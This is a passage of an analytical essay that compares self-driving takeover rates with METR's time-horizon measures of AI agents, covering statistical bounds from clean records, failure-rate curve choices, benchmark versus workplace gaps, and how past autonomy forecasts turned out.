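A record with no interventions at all doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate were r, the chance of n clean miles would be e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The highest rate that fits the record, at 95% confidence, is therefore

upper bound ≈ 3/n

An agent that finishes 300 tasks without help could still need help in 1% of tasks, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 tasks without help. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported crossing the United States, about 2,700 miles, without taking over once. That trip is compatible with an average of one takeover every 900 miles. The later figure from the owners' tracker was one critical takeover per 1,950 miles. At that rate, about a quarter of trips this long would be completed without one.

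Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet was no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded from these figures that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

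Waymo has probably passed the smaller of these distances. Adding 4 million miles a week to its driverless total for February 2026 gives about 360 million by early December. But by the end of 2025, at least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car, though in both crashes other vehicles ran into the Waymo. With two deaths, the bound rises to 6.3/n, or 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is above the human figure. Excluding both deaths would lower the bound to 0.83, but the comparison would then be unfair because the human figure includes people killed in crashes that were someone else's fault.

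Waymo's mileage gives a much more precise estimate of the injury rate than of the death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. At the human rate of 77 injuries per 100 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's data, 125 million miles are enough to measure the injury rate to within 20%.

The bound also holds only if the system stays the same. If Waymo changed its driving software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles, and a month without a death would rule out only rates above roughly 17 deaths per 100 million miles. Anyone who adds up several years of driving assumes that each new version is at least as safe as the last. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the mileage doesn't prove it.

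A clean record is also evidence only about the events it counts. Cruise recorded no takeovers with safety drivers in 2023, which puts its takeover rate below one per 195,000 miles, but that bound did not help predict what happened to its driverless cars.

### Time horizons of AI agents

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to miles between takeovers is the time horizon, a measure introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long a human expert needs for the task, not how long the agent runs. Nobody helps the agent during the test, so a failure roughly corresponds to a point where a person would have had to step in.

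METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. The measured figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The last column shows the 80% horizon calculated from the 50% horizon, assuming a constant failure rate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 95 minutes |
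| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 232 minutes |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon rose by only 43%. The 80% horizon matters more to someone deciding how much work to hand over without checking it. The difference between the two gains may be partly noise, since the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that over the longer run the two horizons doubled at almost the same pace, about every 200 days.

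Newer models have much longer horizons than those in the table. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, summarises a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR published the underlying update in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had already warned that its earlier tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

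The time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

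AI time horizons can grow steadily even when progress on task difficulty is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecaster who extends the early trend may be counting some gains that were easy to make.

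### Whether agents have a half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple explanation for METR's results. He suggests that an agent behaves as if it had a constant chance of failing during each minute a person would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes tasks of a given length half the time would complete tasks twice as long a quarter of the time.

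This is the same formula as for the robotaxi, and it means that horizons shorten sharply as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about a seventieth and the 99.9% horizon about a seven-hundredth. If horizons double every seven months, as they did when Ord wrote, an agent can do tasks of a given length at 99% reliability about four years after it can do them at 50%. If they double every 3.6 months, the delay is under two years.

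Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. In this curve, called a Weibull, the chance of success on a task of length t is

e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale, and k describes how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than his half-life model had implied.

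The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability. METR uses another curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The curves differ less in the table, which covers a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Its 80% horizon is a fifth as long under both flexible curves.

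| Reliability | Constant rate | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 47 seconds | 13 seconds |

An agent that succeeds at half of week-long tasks might therefore be reliable enough only for tasks that take a few minutes if a business accepts one failure in 100. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

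The failure rate may also only appear to fall. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves cannot show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 0.1 failures per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 2 per hour. Agents would then finish 52% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, they would finish 27% of two-hour tasks, but here they finish 42%, because nearly all their successes at that length are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

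METR's results show signs of such a mixture. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had carried the half-life model's risk, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six attempts on at most about 7% of the shortest of these tasks, and on fewer of the longer ones.

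Zhao separates the two explanations by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. In the example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 42% of the time, which is exactly the success rate on two-hour tasks. The two figures are equal for any mixture of constant rates. If two attempts at a task both succeed more often than one attempt at a task twice as long, then doubling a task's length more than doubles its risk.

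Zhao found this pattern for all five leading models in METR's older data. It suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if early mistakes made later ones more likely. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR estimated the human times, and the pattern disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed doing. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that long tasks are harder per hour. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which cannot be confirmed from the data.

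If an agent becomes more likely to fail as a task goes on, a check halfway through a long job is more useful than one near the start. Until someone tests the same task at several lengths, forecasters have no good grounds for assuming that an agent becomes safer to leave alone after working well for three hours.

### From test tasks to office work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs are messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with what OpenAI and Google reported about agents working inside the companies. For the same models, the 80% horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

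The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from models' scores on a general index, so they are not METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of tasks could not be done by anyone, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 85%. An agent with a constant failure rate on the other tasks would then have an 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter than if every task were possible. That would explain some, but not most, of a 33-fold gap.

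Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reports. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which are among the strongest models available. Forecasts of how often people will step in should therefore start from records of real work where they exist, such as OpenAI's figures on unaided completion, and use time horizons mainly to estimate how fast the recorded results might improve.

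### How dated predictions turned out

Predictions about self-driving cars are old enough to check. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He repeated the bet about a dozen times because nearly everyone he met disagreed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored it every year since. The table lists both men's predictions alongside forecasts by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and by companies that announced launch dates.

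| Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016: ride-service cars without steering wheels by 2021 | The developer it funded, Argo AI, closed in 2022 | Too early |
| Christiano, 2016: ten US cities by July 2023 | Waymo passed ten in 2026 | About 3 years too early |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla crosses the country with no human touch by the end of 2017 | An owner reported doing so at the end of 2025, while supervising | 8 years too early |
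| General Motors, 2017: a commercial robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged for driverless rides from 2022 to 2023 | 3 years too early |
| Waymo, 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars and a million trips a day by about 2022 | About 57,000 trips a day in February 2026 | At least 4 years too early |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 | About 8 years too late, if remote help is allowed |
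| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's robotaxi service opened in 2025, in Austin | Too early |
| Musk, January 2025: paid unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began that month with an employee in the passenger seat, who was absent from some rides from January 2026 | About 7 months too early |

Musk and the companies all predicted dates that were too early, and they stood to gain from this because an early date attracts investors, customers and engineers. Christiano stood to lose money by predicting too early a date, and he still did so, but by a much smaller proportion. He allowed seven and a half years for something that took about ten, whereas Musk in 2019 allowed one year for something that had not happened seven years later.

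Sceptics such as Mindell and Brooks made the opposite mistake. Waymo was carrying the public around San Francisco long before the date Brooks gave. But his prediction has not yet failed by his own definition of a self-driving car, which is one that needs no further human control once someone has told it where to go. He argues that this is what the term meant in 2018, and that the public later came to accept an empty driver's seat with people helping remotely.

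Recent forecasts about AI agents have been too cautious, unlike those about cars. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March a model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. The horizon of a working week reported in November is close to her upper figure, although METR had changed its tasks by then. However, Cotra was predicting a test score, while the car forecasters were predicting a service. Her forecast would have looked less cautious if judged by the same models' results inside OpenAI and Google.

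### Which target a forecast should name

The argument over Brooks's score shows how much the judgment of a forecast depends on how autonomy is defined. Autonomy could mean that no person is on site, that no person is on call, or that human time per unit falls below some threshold. Based on Waymo's record, the date would be different for each definition.

| Target | Test applied to Waymo | Date |
|---|---|---|
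| No person on site | The public can ride with no staff in the car | October 2020, near Phoenix |
| Human time below a threshold | Remote staff spend less than 5% of the time a driver would | By February 2026 |
| No person on call | A car has a 99% chance of getting through a week without a stop that needs remote help | The early 2030s, the 2040s or never |

The February date comes from Waymo's published staffing, which meant remote staff could spend at most 4.4% of the time a driver would. Waymo may have crossed the threshold before it published its staffing.

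The last date depends on which view of progress is right. In February, a Waymo car drove about 1,330 miles a week. To have a 99% chance of driving that far without help, it could need help only once per 133,000 miles, a 650-fold improvement on the rate in late 2026. If each tenfold improvement takes 20 to 30 months, as Karpathy's "march of nines" estimate implies, Waymo would get there between 2031 and 2033. If the rate falls with the square root of total mileage, and that mileage doubles every year, it would take until about 2045. If new problems keep arriving as fast as engineers fix old ones, the rate will level off and Waymo will never reach that target.

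Even that improvement would not let Waymo close its operations centre. If each car in a fleet of 20,000 has a 1% chance of needing help in a given week, about 200 cars will need help every week. Someone has to be on call until the whole fleet can go without help, or until the company is willing to leave stranded cars where they are. "No person on call" is therefore a poor target for most forecasts, because a service could cut nearly all of its human work and still need someone on call.

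The target "no person on site" has the opposite weakness. A company can meet it by moving the person to another building, and someone still has to come to the scene if a car later needs towing. The target suits a narrower question, such as whether passengers will travel alone.

For forecasts about cost or jobs, human time per unit is the best target. It falls when a machine takes over work and stays the same when the work only moves to another job title. The threshold has to cover all the work. Waymo's 4.4% leaves out cleaning, charging and roadside recovery, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate that at least 24% of frontline jobs would remain. A service could fall below a 5% threshold for remote help while staying above a 20% threshold for all frontline work.

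One usable forecast is that by the end of 2030, some robotaxi service with at least 10,000 cars will use less than three minutes of paid frontline work per ride, averaged over a year and including contractors. Because companies rarely publish their staffing, the forecaster should also specify which records will be used to check it. An average hides rare emergencies, so a city planning for a power cut would do better to estimate how many cars could be stuck at once and how quickly people could move them.

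### How far driving resembles software work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts driving and software on the same scale by counting an hour of driving without a takeover as success at an hour-long task. METR used takeovers logged by Tesla owners to estimate that the time horizon of Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled about every 20 months, compared with two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed for the comparison.

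If both trends continued for five years, Tesla's horizon would grow eightfold, while an agent's horizon, at the latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling, would grow about 100,000-fold. The second figure deserves little trust because no one can measure even today's longest horizons well, but slow progress in driving is also weak evidence that progress in software will be slow.

Systems with similar horizons can need very different amounts of human involvement. At METR's assumed speeds and with equal city and highway miles, the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical takeover in 2026 is about 49 hours of driving, which gives a 50% horizon of 34 hours. That is close to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week. Yet at that rate, a Tesla would have a 1% chance of needing a critical takeover in every half-hour of driving, which is far too high for an unsupervised car. A software company might let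 an agent attempt a week's work with a 50% chance of success if it could discard a bad result.

An agent can also attempt a software task more than once. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one success, and automatic tests may be able to identify it. Repetition helps less when the agent always fails at certain tasks. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have even odds, three attempts raise the success rate only from 50% to 62.5%. A person still has to deal with the tasks that fail, or decide that nobody will do them.

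Errors are not always easy to fix, either. A programmer can reverse a change to a web page in seconds, but cannot take back an email or a payment, or restore a deleted customer record that has no backup. A subtle fault may also spread into other work for months before anyone notices it. Experience with automated driving is more relevant to tasks like these, because a company has a reason to keep somebody watching until failures are very rare.

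Driving is the easier case in one respect, because a robotaxi makes the same kind of trip every day within a domain its company chose, and everyone can tell whether it arrived. Software agents receive new kinds of work as they improve, and people often disagree about whether a result is good. The agents' intervention rate may therefore stay high longer than a robotaxi's at the same level of skill, even if people stop watching them sooner.

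The history of self-driving cars is thus a poor guide to how quickly agents will improve, and it probably suggests too late a date for when people will let them run unwatched on work that is easy to test and undo. It is more useful for predicting what happens after that. Cars ran without a driver in the seat years before they could run without staff in an operations centre, and many forecasters had predicted a date only for the first change. An office could likewise let agents run overnight and still depend on people to review their work in the morning.
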